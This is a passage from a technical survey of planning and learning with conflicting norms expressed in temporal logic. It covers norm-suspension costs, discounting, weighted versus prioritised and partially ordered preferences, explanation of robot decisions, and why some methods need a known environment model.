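Cost(x, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × [ price of the suspensions + γ × (lowest Cost in x′) ]

Here x is a state of the product and x′ the next one. The calculation runs twice:

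1. Inside each accepting region, it finds the lowest expected cost of staying there forever.
2. Over the whole product, it starts with these results for the states in accepting regions and with the highest possible cost for all others, then repeats until the values settle. The highest possible cost is the sum of all weights divided by 1 − γ. For the robot's four norms and γ = 0.99, it is 40,206 / 0.01 = 4,020,600. States from which the agent can reach no accepting region keep this value, so the agent avoids them.

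In the first calculation, the lowest-cost actions within a region may never reach the states that must recur. If a robot has a duty to inspect a boiler repeatedly, putting off the inspection might have the lowest cost at every step, and the automaton would never accept the run. One remedy is to take a random action from the region's selection with a small probability ε, which guarantees that every state recurs but sometimes suspends a norm unnecessarily. In practice, Kasenberg and Scheutz got better results by discarding all but the lowest-cost actions and searching for end components again among those that remained. This removed the problem in every domain they tested.

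### Reinterpreting the past

The agent often cannot know in advance whether it will need to suspend a norm. Suppose a room is clean, but the human in it makes a mess with probability 0.2 at each step. If the robot has to decide whether to suspend N1 when it chooses its action, suspending costs 1 even if no mess appears, while keeping N1 risks a permanent violation. If it decides after seeing the next state, it incurs this cost only when there is a mess, so its expected cost for that step is 0.2. In the original paper's product MDP, the agent makes this decision together with its action, whereas in the companion paper's equation it decides after the outcome.

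While it is running, the agent can also revise earlier decisions. At each step, it considers every state of the product that it could now be in, depending on which norms it kept or suspended along the way. For each such state x, it knows C(x), the lowest price of a series of decisions that leads there given what has actually happened. It assumes that it is in the state with the lowest value of

C(x) + γᵗ⁺¹ × (lowest expected future cost from x)

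and acts accordingly. The agent updates the list of candidates after each step, which saves it from going through the whole history again.

The merchant's duty to visit the market before sundown illustrates this procedure. A merchant spends one step at home, which moves the automaton from "idle" to "pending", and then stays in the forest too long. At sunset, when the automaton is about to enter "broken", the merchant can reinterpret its history as if it had suspended the norm at home. Under that reinterpretation, the automaton never left "idle", so the duty never began. This exposes a weakness in the measure, which counts at most one suspension whether the merchant arrives a minute late or never goes to market.

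Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the badness of a violation depends mainly on how long it lasts, and acknowledge that this is probably false of real moral norms. In the merchant's case, the measure doesn't even track duration, because deleting the step that triggers an obligation carries a smaller penalty than deleting the steps that fail to meet it. A designer who chooses this measure has to check each formula for such shortcuts. Kasenberg and Scheutz believe other measures of violation would fit into the same framework.

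### The vacuum robot's four scenarios

Kasenberg and Scheutz ran their experiments in two simulated rooms. The robot starts in the first room and a human in the second. At each step, the human changes rooms with probability 0.125 and, except in the last scenario, makes a harmless mess with probability 0.2. Vacuuming drains the battery, which the robot can recharge only at a docking station. The discount factor is 0.99.

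In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm N1, but it cannot satisfy it because the human keeps making messes and the battery runs down. If the robot let its battery die, it would have to suspend N1 forever, at a cost approaching 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. So it vacuums in both rooms for as long as it can, then docks and leaves some dirt while it recharges.

The second scenario adds N2, the norm against damage, and a puddle of water that evaporates in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while vacuuming the puddle would damage the robot, at a cost of 200 for a single step. The robot therefore waits, and if the human makes a mess next door in the meantime, it goes and cleans that up.

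In the third case, broken glass lies on the floor of the first room. Vacuuming it damages the robot, but the glass injures the human on every visit, and the robot cannot warn them. Leaving the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, which includes the chance that the human walks in. Vacuuming it immediately carries a penalty of only 200, so the robot does that despite the damage.

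In the fourth, the robot can warn the human, who is talking on the phone. After a warning, the human can enter the room with the glass safely. Reaching the human takes one step, and the call is still going on by then with probability 0.8. The robot could then leave the glass where it is and never satisfy N1 again. This plan costs

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

which is less than the 200 for vacuuming. The robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass on the floor forever. Although the scenario is about interrupting phone calls, the interruption accounts for less than 4 of the 104 points. The choice between warning and vacuuming depends almost entirely on how a permanently dirty floor compares with one step of damage.

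Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, reports that the behaviour in every simulated domain matched the researchers' intuitions about what was right, given the norms and their weights. The researchers used no stricter standard. The experiments show that the planner makes the trade-offs the weights imply, but the researchers chose those weights, and other people might not share their intuitions.

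### Should future violations count for less?

The robot's decision in the phone-call scenario depends on the discount factor. Kasenberg and Scheutz used only 0.99. Putting 0.999 into their formula instead raises the cost of never cleaning again from 100 to 1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000. Warning the human and leaving the glass then costs 3.996 + 1,000, or about 1,004, while vacuuming it up at once still costs 200, so the robot should vacuum up the glass and damage itself. With the same norms, weights and rooms, the decision changes at a discount factor of about 0.9949.

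This happens because the total discounted penalty for violating a norm with weight w can never exceed w / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the limit for N1 is 100, so no amount of dirt can outweigh one immediate step of damage. At γ = 0.999, the limit is 1,000, so enough dirt can outweigh it. Someone who reads only the list of weights will not notice this difference.

Discounting also gives the robot a reason to postpone a violation. With a discount factor of 0.99, postponing the damage by one step saves 200 × 0.01 = 2 points, while leaving the glass for that step loses 1. The comparison is the same at every later step, so a robot that has warned the human never vacuums. With a discount factor of 0.999, postponing saves only 0.2 points, so vacuuming immediately is better.

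The effect of discounting is hard to accept for grave harms. With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury 1,055 steps in the future (less than 18 minutes if a step lasts a second) adds less than 1 point to the violation cost, so it counts for less than a dirty floor now.

Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should be discounted, but they discount them so that the planner can compare policies. In the first scenario, every policy breaks N1 infinitely often, so without discounting every policy would have an infinite cost. One could also defend discounting by interpreting γ as the probability that the robot is still operating at the next step. A γ of 0.99 would then mean an average life of 100 steps, and the designer should choose the value from facts about the robot. The published value is not based on such facts.

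Kasenberg and Scheutz consider two alternatives. The first is to count violations without a discount up to a fixed horizon. This is also short-sighted, since violations after the horizon don't count. It would not make the phone-call decision more stable either. The warning plan has a cost of 104 with a horizon of 100 steps and 304 with a horizon of 300, so the robot warns the human in the first case and vacuums in the second. The second alternative is to minimise the average cost per step over an endless run. A floor that stays dirty then has an average cost of 1, while a single step of damage averages out to 0, so the robot would clean up the glass. But a single injury also averages out to 0, so the robot would have no reason to prevent it. They suggest that a hybrid might work but do not develop one.

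This difficulty largely disappears in tasks that are certain to end, because the sum is finite without a discount and a distant violation can keep its full weight. Leaving out the discount would suit the merchant, whose game ends, but not a robot that is supposed to clean forever.

### The price of more norms

The product MDP grows quickly. In the surveillance example of Ding and colleagues, the environment has only 15 states, but the automaton for the single formula has 52, so the product has 780. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method requires an automaton for every norm, and each norm also doubles the number of actions. Twenty norms would give every ordinary action about a million versions, and most human environments have more than twenty. The planner also requires all the transition probabilities, such as the 0.125 probability that the human changes rooms, although Kasenberg and Scheutz concede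 that an agent rarely knows them.

The method's running time and memory use grow exponentially with the number of norms. In their companion paper, Kasenberg and Scheutz say that this makes it impractical for real systems, and they propose heuristics to pick out the norms likely to matter in a given situation. These heuristics would also have to anticipate which norms will matter later, because a robot that ignores the norm about interrupting people until somebody is on the phone cannot plan to deliver its warning before the call begins.

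### Where the weights come from

Somebody has to choose the weights, and their effects are not obvious even in a tiny environment. Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this in a grid of three by three cells. The agent starts at the bottom left. It ought always to be in the "good" cell at the top left and never in the "bad" cell between the two. A move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other three directions. The behaviour depends on how many times heavier the norm against the bad cell is than the other norm:

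- Below about 1.82, the agent walks straight through the bad cell.
- Between 1.82 and 9.5, it tries to go through the centre of the grid.
- Between 9.5 and 14, it takes the long way round along the right-hand side.
- Above 14, it ignores the good cell and concentrates on avoiding the bad one.

Few designers would guess these thresholds, so Kasenberg and Scheutz propose in a companion paper to learn the weights from demonstrations. The learner receives a list of possible norms and adjusts their weights until the resulting behaviour resembles the demonstrator's. Kasenberg and Scheutz picked one set of weights from each of the four ranges, generated ten runs of ten steps with their own planner, and added two false norms to the list, such as one to stay out of the good cell.

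In the first three cases, the learned weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the fourth, the learner gave some weight to a false norm and chose wrong actions in some states. The learned weights often differed from the originals. Where the two true norms had equal weights, the learner made one about twice as heavy as the other, since both settings lead to the same path in the demonstration grid. In a different environment, the two settings could lead to different behaviour. The demonstrators were also perfectly consistent programs, and people can't be expected to be as consistent.

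Recent work on vehicles also looks for the least bad violation, but without adding up weights. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), a first planner looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule. If it finds none, perhaps because another driver has broken a traffic rule, a second planner compares the possible violations by a strict ranking of the rules. The paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve such manoeuvres, because the vehicle breaks a rule on purpose.

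## Ranking norms by preference

Weights put a price on every norm, so a large enough number of small wrongs can outweigh a grave one. A designer may object to that trade, or may not know what the price should be. Other orderings do without prices. Suppose a merchant has two norms, one against fighting and one against felling trees, and can take three routes to the market:

| Route | Fights | Trees felled | Weights (5 per fight, 1 per tree) | Lexicographic, fights first | "No fights, or failing that, no felled trees" | Partial order, norms unranked |
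|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 0 | best (5) | worst | worst | no route beats it |
| Forest | 0 | 6 | second (6) | best | joint best | no route beats it |
| Deep forest | 0 | 9 | worst (9) | second | joint best | worse than Forest |

With weights, the merchant takes the road, which has the lowest total.

A lexicographic order ranks the routes by the higher norm first and uses the lower norm only to break ties. The road involves a fight, so it ranks last, however many trees are lost on the other routes. When outcomes are uncertain, even the slightest difference in the risk of a fight outweighs any number of trees.

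An ordered disjunction has the form "A, or failing that, B". A route gets the top grade if it meets A and the second grade if it meets only B. It fails if it meets neither. The two forest routes tie because both meet A, so B no longer matters. A route with both a fight and a felled tree would fail because it meets neither option.

A partial order leaves some pairs unranked. If nobody has said which of the two norms matters more, one route beats another only if it is at least as good on both norms and better on one. The forest beats the deep forest, but neither can be compared with the road. Incomparable routes are not equally good. If the road and the deep forest were equally good, the forest would also be better than the road, because it is better than the deep forest.

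### Priorities and weights together

*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) combines the first two orderings. Each objective is a temporal-logic formula with a priority and a weight. Within a priority level, the planner trades objectives off by weight. For example, a robot that can satisfy either φ₁ alone or both φ₂ and φ₃ chooses φ₁ only if w₁ is greater than w₂ + w₃. The planner never gives up a higher-priority objective for any number of lower-priority ones.

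This planner differs from the 2018 one in two further ways. It accepts only formulas that a finite run can settle, namely goals that the robot can achieve once and for all and prohibitions that it can break once and for all. It also counts each violation once instead of charging for every time step. Each formula has a satisfaction level of 1 for an achieved goal, −1 for a broken prohibition and 0 otherwise. For each priority level p, the planner computes

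total(p) = Σ weight × satisfaction level, over the objectives with priority p

and compares two runs at the highest priority where their totals differ.

Each satisfaction level changes at most once, so the planner needs no discount factor and avoids the trouble discounting caused for the vacuum robot. But a norm that the robot breaks for one step now counts the same as one it breaks permanently.

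The example environment, ShopWorld, is a shop to which a user has sent a robot for an object. The robot can pick the object up, put it down, buy it or leave. It has a goal of priority 0 and a prohibition of priority 1, each with weight 1:

goal = eventually ( left the store and holding the object )

prohibition = always not ( left the store, holding the object, and object not bought )

If the robot can't afford the object, it can leave without it, which scores 0 at both priority levels, or steal it, which scores −1 at priority 1 and +1 at priority 0. The planner compares priority 1 first, so the robot leaves without the object. If the designer had given both formulas the same priority, both options would total 0 and the planner would rank them equally.

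A larger weight on theft would also prevent this. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that weights can imitate priorities if each higher weight exceeds the sum of all the lower ones. They prefer separate priorities partly because the designer may not know how many objects the environment contains. Suppose the user wants everything from a locked storeroom, with a weight of 1 per item, and the robot has a rule against forcing the door. A weight of 10 on that rule would keep the robot from forcing the door if the room held nine items, but not if it held twenty. Giving the rule a higher priority would prevent this however many items there were.

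The implemented system can count violations by object, so stealing two things is treated as worse than stealing one. It uses an extension of temporal logic called violation enumeration language, whose formulas can contain a variable that stands for each object in turn.

### Answering "why" questions

The 2020 paper is mainly about explaining what the robot has done. A user asks "why ψ?", where ψ is a temporal-logic formula about the robot's behaviour, for instance "the robot never left the store holding the watch". The program answers in up to three steps:

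1. It checks whether ψ is true of the actual run. If not, the question has a false premise, and the answer corrects it.
2. It looks for any possible run in which ψ is false. If there is none, the answer is that the alternative was impossible.
3. Otherwise, it adds "not ψ" to the robot's objectives with a priority above all the others, and plans again. The result is the best run in which ψ is false. The answer compares the violations in this run with those in the actual one.

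In a larger version of ShopWorld, the user wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. It buys the glasses and leaves. When asked why it didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses. When asked why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.

The third step applies when the user asks why the robot did not leave the store holding everything. The robot replies that it could have done so, but would have broken more important rules. If the user asks how, it describes picking up both objects, buying the watch and walking out. The robot still pays for one object in this hypothetical because the program searches for the least bad alternative, and stealing one object is better than stealing two.

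The comparison can also reveal a tie. In the companion paper, *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), the user asks why the robot bought the glasses. The robot answers that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, by buying the watch.

Each explanation also stores the smallest set of facts that proves a violation. If the robot had stolen a single object by picking it up and walking out, three facts about step 2 would be enough: the robot has left the store, is holding the object, and has not bought it. Someone who knows the rule but did not watch the robot could use them to check whether the robot broke it. The spoken answers do not yet use these facts.

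The robot's explanations justify its actions by appealing to the ranking, which is itself left unjustified. When the user asks why stealing the glasses would have been worse, the robot answers that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch, which only restates the priorities the designer entered. The answer "it was impossible" also leaves out the reason, here a lack of money.

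The 2019 study tested the dialogues on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants rated the system above two simpler versions for intelligibility and for how well they understood the robot, and above one of the two for trust in the robot's ability to obey rules. All three versions used the same explanation algorithm and differed mainly in how they turned its output into English. As Kasenberg and colleagues point out, the study therefore did not test whether the algorithm itself is useful.

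The planner can handle random outcomes, but the explanations require a deterministic environment, in which every action has a single known outcome. Otherwise there would be no single alternative run to compare with the actual one, which might have gone badly only through bad luck. The robot must also know how its environment works, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of objectives. In their conference slides, Kasenberg and colleagues call the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains".

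### Scoring second-best outcomes

Ordered disjunction comes from qualitative choice logic, which Brewka, Benferhat and Le Berre published in 2004. Benferhat and Sedki later added prioritised conjunction, which represents wanting two things, the first more than the second. In *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023), Li, Rahmani and Fu apply both operators to LTLf formulas and plan in stochastic environments.

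Their language grades each run by a whole number, its satisfaction degree, where 1 is best. The rules also use the number of options in a formula, written opt:

- A plain LTLf formula has one option. A run that satisfies it has degree 1.
- "A, or failing that, B" has opt(A) + opt(B) options. A run that satisfies A keeps its degree for A. A run that satisfies only B has its degree for B plus opt(A).
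- "A and, less importantly, B" has opt(A) × opt(B) options. A run with degree i for A and j for B has degree opt(B) × (i − 1) + j. A run that fails either part altogether fails the whole.

The third rule orders pairs lexicographically, comparing them by A first and by B only when A is tied. If A and B have two options each, the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2) receive the degrees 1, 2, 3 and 4.

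A run that satisfies the formula to degree k has a dissatisfaction score of k / (opt + 1), where opt is the number of degrees to which a run can satisfy the formula. A run that doesn't satisfy the formula scores 1. The formula "visit b, or failing that, visit a or c" has two degrees, so a run that visits b scores 1/3, a run that visits a or c but not b scores 2/3, and a run that visits none of them scores 1.

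To compute these scores, Li and colleagues build a weighted automaton. They start with the ordinary automaton for each LTLf formula and run all of them side by side. Every step has weight 0 except the last, when the robot ends the run. The automaton then outputs the degree k, or 0 if the run has failed. In the product with the MDP, the robot receives a reward only at this last step:

reward = opt + 1 − k if the run satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise

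The expected reward of a policy equals (opt + 1) × (1 − its expected dissatisfaction score). A policy that maximises expected reward therefore minimises the expected dissatisfaction score, and a standard planner can find it if the transition probabilities are known.

Li and colleagues' case study uses a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the robot to an unintended cell. If the robot enters a hole, it is stuck. They compared the best policy for "visit b, or failing that, visit a or c" with a policy that maximises the chance of visiting any of the three regions. As intended, from most starting cells the first policy was more likely to reach b, and the second was more likely to reach a or c. Planning took at most a tenth of a second for each formula.

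A second test used prioritised conjunction to combine this formula with another, which asks for visits to a, b and c in that order or, failing that, a shorter sequence ending in c. When an extra hole blocked the way to a, a robot starting in the upper left corner could no longer reach c, so it could not satisfy the second formula. Every policy from that corner therefore had a value of zero, whatever it achieved on the first formula. The joint formula Φ has the same defect.

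The prioritised conjunction of two plain formulas is the same as an ordinary "and", so it can't rank the ways of breaking them. A designer can avoid this by giving each part a last option that is always true: "N₁, or failing that, anything" and, less importantly, "N₂, or failing that, anything". This formula has four grades, from best to worst, for keeping both norms, only N₁, only N₂, and neither.

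Because the scores are evenly spaced, they also contain a preference that nobody has stated. A policy that is certain to achieve the second option scores the same as one with an even chance of achieving the first option or neither. For example, a merchant ought to stay out of danger or, failing that, unload whenever it is in danger. One road always passes a dangerous cell where the merchant can unload, and has a score of 2/3, or about 0.67. Another road avoids danger 55% of the time, but otherwise leads into an ambush with no chance to unload. Its expected score is 0.55 × 1/3 + 0.45 × 1, or about 0.63. Lower scores are better, so the merchant takes the risk.

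Adding a third option that neither road ever achieves by itself, such as calling for help, changes the scores of the first two options to 1/4 and 2/4. The safe road then scores 0.5 and the risky one about 0.59, so the merchant switches to the safe road, although neither road has changed. A designer who specifies only an order still gets numerical weights, which depend on how many options the formula lists.

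### Outcomes that nobody has ranked

The planners described so far can all compare any two outcomes. Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, give two reasons for not requiring this. Asking a user about every pair is impractical when there are many outcomes, and some outcomes, such as sacrificing passengers and sacrificing pedestrians, may have no common measure.

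The planner uses a preference automaton, which tracks all the formulas at once, like a product of ordinary automata. It arranges groups of states in a graph of preferences rather than just marking some states as accepting. Two runs are incomparable if the graph does not rank the states they reach relative to each other.

In one example, a cleaning robot with a limited battery moves on a grid where some cells push it in random directions. Visiting either B or E is better than visiting A, but nobody has compared B with E. From one cell, with four units of battery, the robot can't guarantee that it will reach B or guarantee that it will reach E, but moving west guarantees that it will reach one of them. Either is better than A, so it moves west. In general, the planner looks for moves that may improve the best outcome the robot can guarantee, without risking a worse one.

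This approach considers only whether an improvement is possible or certain, not how likely it is. It also covers only goals of reaching something. Kulkarni and Fu leave formulas of the form "always not φ" to future work, so the approach excludes most prohibitions.

*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) removes both limits for runs that are certain to end. In its example, a robot bee pollinates a garden for its owner, Bob, who distinguishes four outcomes. The best is to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower. The worst is to pollinate no tulips and at most one other kind. Pollinating two kinds but not tulips first, and pollinating only tulips, both fall in between, and Bob doesn't compare them with each other.

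Since each policy leads to several outcomes with different probabilities, the planner has to extend Bob's preferences from outcomes to probability distributions. There are several ways to do so, and they can disagree. The paper illustrates this with abstract outcomes that have the same structure as Bob's:

| Policy | Best | First middle outcome | Second middle outcome | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
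| X | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The "weak" order compares policies by how likely they are to achieve each outcome or a better one. Y achieves the best outcome with probability 0.3 and X with probability 0, and they tie on the rest, so Y wins. The "weak*" order compares policies by how likely they are to avoid each outcome and everything below it. X avoids the worst outcome with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.5, and they tie on the rest, so X wins. The "strong" order uses both comparisons, and under it neither policy wins.

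If the worst outcome is a serious violation, the weak order ranks the policy that commits it half the time above the one that commits it a fifth of the time, so weak* looks like the safer choice for norms. The earlier conference version, *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022), had only the weak order.

Under each order, the planner looks for policies that no other policy beats. Rahmani and colleagues show that it can find them with standard multi-objective methods by treating each probability being compared as an objective. Often more than one policy remains, and someone still has to choose among them. A partial order therefore rules out policies that another policy beats, but it doesn't settle a conflict between two unranked norms.

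Later papers use the same kind of automaton in other settings. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) applies it to games and points to an online tool that constructs it from a list of preferences. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses how to learn preferences that nobody has written down.

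### Goals or norms?

Apart from the 2019 paper on justifications, this work is about users' preferences, and one can object that a ranked list of goals is not a set of norms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) raises a related objection to the 2018 planner, which handles only conflicts between weighted rules about what to do. Actual normative systems also contain constitutive norms and context-dependent definitions, and it may be impossible to list every violation in advance. Assigning priorities does not solve these problems. In ShopWorld, for example, "bought" is a label, and the robot has no rules about what counts as buying.

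The dialogues in the 2019 paper show the problem. When the user asks which rules the robot broke, it answers, "I did not leave the store while holding the watch." Most people would call that an unfinished errand rather than a broken rule. The planner does not distinguish the two, because it represents both the errand and the ban on theft as formulas with a priority. This does no harm when the robot chooses its actions, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the robot has done wrong.

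Permissions are also missing. The language of Li and colleagues does not even let a designer negate a preference, because the negation would be ambiguous. Denying "a flight, or failing that, a train" could mean that the train is better, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable.

Ranking works better for contrary-to-duty obligations. Under the norm "Never in danger, or failing that, unload whenever in danger", a merchant scores 1/3 if it stays out of danger, 2/3 if it enters danger and unloads, and 1 if it enters and fights. No single formula Φ could separate these three classes. Unloading earns only the second-best score, so it doesn't make up for having entered danger, which fits the stricter, sub-ideal reading of such norms.

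The resemblance ends after the first violation. A merchant that has entered one dangerous cell can no longer achieve the first option, so its score stays at 2/3 even if it enters nine more and unloads in each. The norm against entering dangerous cells still holds, but it no longer influences the merchant's behaviour. Ordered disjunction also treats the merchant's conduct as satisfying the formula to a lower degree and does not record a violation.

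If a planner counts violations of the merchant's two norms separately, it ranks staying out above unloading, and unloading above fighting, whether it compares the counts by weights, by priorities in either order or by a partial order. These norms therefore need no special operator, or even a ranking, which is necessary only when keeping one norm means breaking another.

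## Why many methods need a known environment model

The planners described so far take the transition probabilities as given. Neufeld and colleagues say that three of them (the norm-suspending planner of 2018, the priority planner of 2020 and the planner for ordered disjunctions) work only with a model. Kasenberg and Scheutz, and later Kasenberg and colleagues, listed removing this requirement as future work. Methods rely on a model for several separate reasons, some much stronger than others.

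### Convenience

Value iteration and linear programs use the transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), so they cannot run without them, but this doesn't show that the problem itself requires them. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) assumes only a simulator with two functions, one that resets the environment to its initial state and one that carries out an action and returns the next state. From this, a programmer can build a simulator of the product MDP without knowing any of the probabilities. The new simulator stores the automaton's state, passes each action to the original simulator and uses the labels it gets back to update the automaton.

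Q-learning could therefore replace some of the planners. In the method of Li and colleagues, the robot gets one reward at the end of the run, which a learner can receive as easily as a planner can compute it. The designer would only have to limit each run's length so that the robot can't postpone the end forever.

The suspension method is also easy to convert to learning without an environment model if every norm has the form "always not φ". After each step, a program checks whether the new labels would move a norm's automaton to "broken". If so, it leaves the automaton in its current state and subtracts the norm's weight from the reward. A Q-learner that receives these rewards minimises the same discounted violation cost as the planner.

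Unlike a Q-learning agent, a planner with a model can compute a new policy without new trials when the norms change, because the transition probabilities stay the same. The program that answers "why" questions relies on this, because each question adds an objective that the robot never had, and a Q-table learned for the old objectives doesn't contain the answer.

### Knowing what is possible

For endless runs, the planners look for accepting end components, the regions where an agent can stay forever and keep satisfying its norms. Whether a region is an end component depends only on which transitions have a probability above zero. A planner can therefore find the end components from the transition graph, which records those transitions, without knowing their exact probabilities.

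A learner cannot be sure of the environment's transition graph, because no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. Suppose a robot ought to inspect a boiler repeatedly, and the door to the boiler room might lock permanently behind the robot. The door has never locked in 1,000 simulated passages. If the probability of locking is zero, the robot can comply forever. But the probability could be 0.003, since such a door has about a 5% chance of never locking in 1,000 passages, and then the robot is certain to be locked out eventually.

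Someone who knows the building can answer the question by looking at the lock. Knowing only a minimum probability for the possible transitions also helps. If each has a probability of at least 0.05, a robot that tries an action 135 times in the same state has less than one chance in a thousand of missing a given possible outcome.

This is a serious reason to want a model, but it justifies requiring only the graph of possible transitions, not their exact probabilities. It also applies mostly to endless runs, because when a run ends, a program can check the automaton's last state without computing end components.

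### Tiny probabilities in endless runs

Two papers from 2021 state this difficulty as theorems, using a standard called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). An algorithm meets this standard if, after a number of steps that can be calculated in advance, it very probably delivers a policy that is close to the best. The number of steps may depend on how many states and actions there are, and on how close and how probable the result should be, but not on the transition probabilities, since the learner doesn't know them.

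An example adapted from Alur and colleagues shows the obstacle. A robot ought never to be damaged, and it can either stay in the hall or move permanently to the cellar. In one of these rooms, a pipe has a one-in-a-million chance of bursting over the robot at each step, while in the other it never bursts. Over an endless run, the robot is certain to comply with the norm in the safe room and certain to violate it in the other. But a robot that spends 10,000 steps in the unsafe room has a 99% chance of seeing no burst. Longer practice does not remove the problem, because the pipe could burst a thousand times less often.

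Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, calculated how much practice a similar pair of environments requires. Two actions look the same at first, because each usually leaves the agent where it is. With probability p, one of them leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, and the two environments differ only in which action does which. The argument has three steps:

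1. Until the agent has seen one of these rare transitions, its data are the same in both environments. It can only guess, so in at least one of them it fails at least half the time.
2. The probability of seeing no rare transition in N steps is at least (1 − p)ᴺ.
3. The probability of failure is therefore at least ½ (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep it at or below d, the agent needs N ≥ log(2d) / log(1 − p) steps.

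For d = 0.1, this is 1,609 steps if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The number grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Yang and colleagues then proved that the same bound holds for every LTL formula that no fixed number of steps can settle. Each such formula has a run whose verdict could still change after any number of steps. For "always not at danger", an example is the run in which the merchant stays at home forever, because the merchant could enter a dangerous cell at any step. The labels of such a run can be placed on the twin environments so that satisfying the formula means reaching the goal. Alur and colleagues independently proved a narrower result, that no PAC algorithm exists for safety properties.

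Yang and colleagues ran several published learning algorithms on their twin environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more steps the algorithms needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time. Someone who doesn't know p therefore can't tell whether a given amount of training was enough.

These theorems apply to model-based learning too, because the proof covers algorithms that can try any action in any state and estimate a model from the results. Only information that doesn't come from samples helps, and it has to be accurate. Alur and colleagues describe an environment in which two probabilities are exactly 1. A planner that assumes they are slightly less than 1 chooses a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0, although another policy satisfies it with certainty.

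### Why finite tasks escape

Yang and colleagues also proved the converse, that an algorithm with a PAC guarantee exists for any formula that is settled within a fixed number of steps.

When a task has a fixed length, an event too improbable for the robot to notice while practising is also too improbable to do much harm. In the pipe example, suppose the task lasts 1,000 steps. If the probability of a burst is one in a million per step, a robot in the wrong room is damaged in only about one in 1,000 tasks, so the choice of room hardly matters. If the probability is one in ten thousand, the robot is damaged in about 9.5% of tasks, so the choice does matter. But a robot that practises in that room for 100 tasks can expect about ten bursts and is very unlikely to miss them all.

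The merchant benefits from this because its game stops after a set number of steps. Using LTLf instead of LTL isn't enough by itself, because LTLf runs are finite but can have any length. A robot that decides when to stop, for example, has no fixed horizon.

Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 200 on damage, standing in the wrong room forever adds only 200 × 0.000001 × 100 = 0.02 points to the violation cost. Discounting, which let the vacuum robot leave broken glass on the floor forever, also makes it possible to learn the robot's policy with a guarantee. PAC algorithms for discounted rewards have existed for years.

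The learnability theorems are a strong reason to require a known environment model when norms must hold forever without discounting, but they give no reason to require one for tasks with a deadline.

### Exact ties

A strict ranking of norms is also hard to learn, because the second norm counts only when there is a tie on the first. A planner can often establish that two values are equal, but a learner has only estimates, which are almost never exactly equal.

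Suppose the merchant's first norm forbids fighting and its second forbids felling trees. Two roads lead to the market, and on each the merchant ends up in a fight a quarter of the time. It also has to fell six trees on the left road, but none on the right. The expected number of fights is 0.25 on both roads, so the merchant should choose by the second norm and take the right road.

A merchant that doesn't know these numbers tries each road 1,000 times and counts the fights. The two counts are equal only about 2% of the time. Otherwise one road appears slightly safer, and the merchant takes it without considering the trees, so it chooses the left road about 49% of the time. More practice makes this worse. After 100,000 trials of each road, the estimates are ten times as accurate, but the chance of a tie falls to about 0.2%.

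The usual remedy is slack, which means treating two values as equal if they differ by less than a set amount. With a slack of 0.05 fights, the merchant in the first experiment considers the second norm about 99% of the time. But slack also lets the merchant accept up to 0.05 additional fights at every decision to save trees, which a strict ranking should rule out. Over twenty decisions, this can add up to a whole fight.

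Planners also need some slack, because computers round their numbers (on most of them, 0.1 + 0.2 is not exactly 0.3) and value iteration stops before the values have settled completely. But their slack can be as small as a billionth, while a learner's has to be as large as the noise in its estimates.

Ties are also no problem where the agent can avoid violations altogether. If the table entries for a norm start at zero and the agent lowers them only after a violation, any action after which it can always comply keeps a value of exactly zero. The noise appears where some violation depends on chance or can't be avoided, and these are the situations for which a designer ranks the norms.

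Another option is to turn the ranking into punishment weights, which a learner can add up without a model. But Neufeld and colleagues calculate these weights before training with a form of value iteration that uses a model, so their method still needs one even though the agent learns without it.

### Learning a punishment by incurring it

A learner discovers a punishment by committing the violation, and one violation is often not enough. For example, a merchant trained without norms might have a table of action values that holds 50 for extracting wood at a certain tree and 0 for every other action there. The designer then adds a punishment of 100 for extracting wood. If nothing else of value follows, the update target is 50 − 100 = −50. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry falls to 40 after the first violation and is still about 3 after the sixth. It drops below zero, making another action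 look better, only after the seventh.

The table has separate entries for other trees, other inventories and other states of the norms' automata, and the merchant has to correct them one by one. Even then, the violations continue. If the merchant chooses at random among five actions 10% of the time, it extracts wood on 2% of its steps beside a tree.

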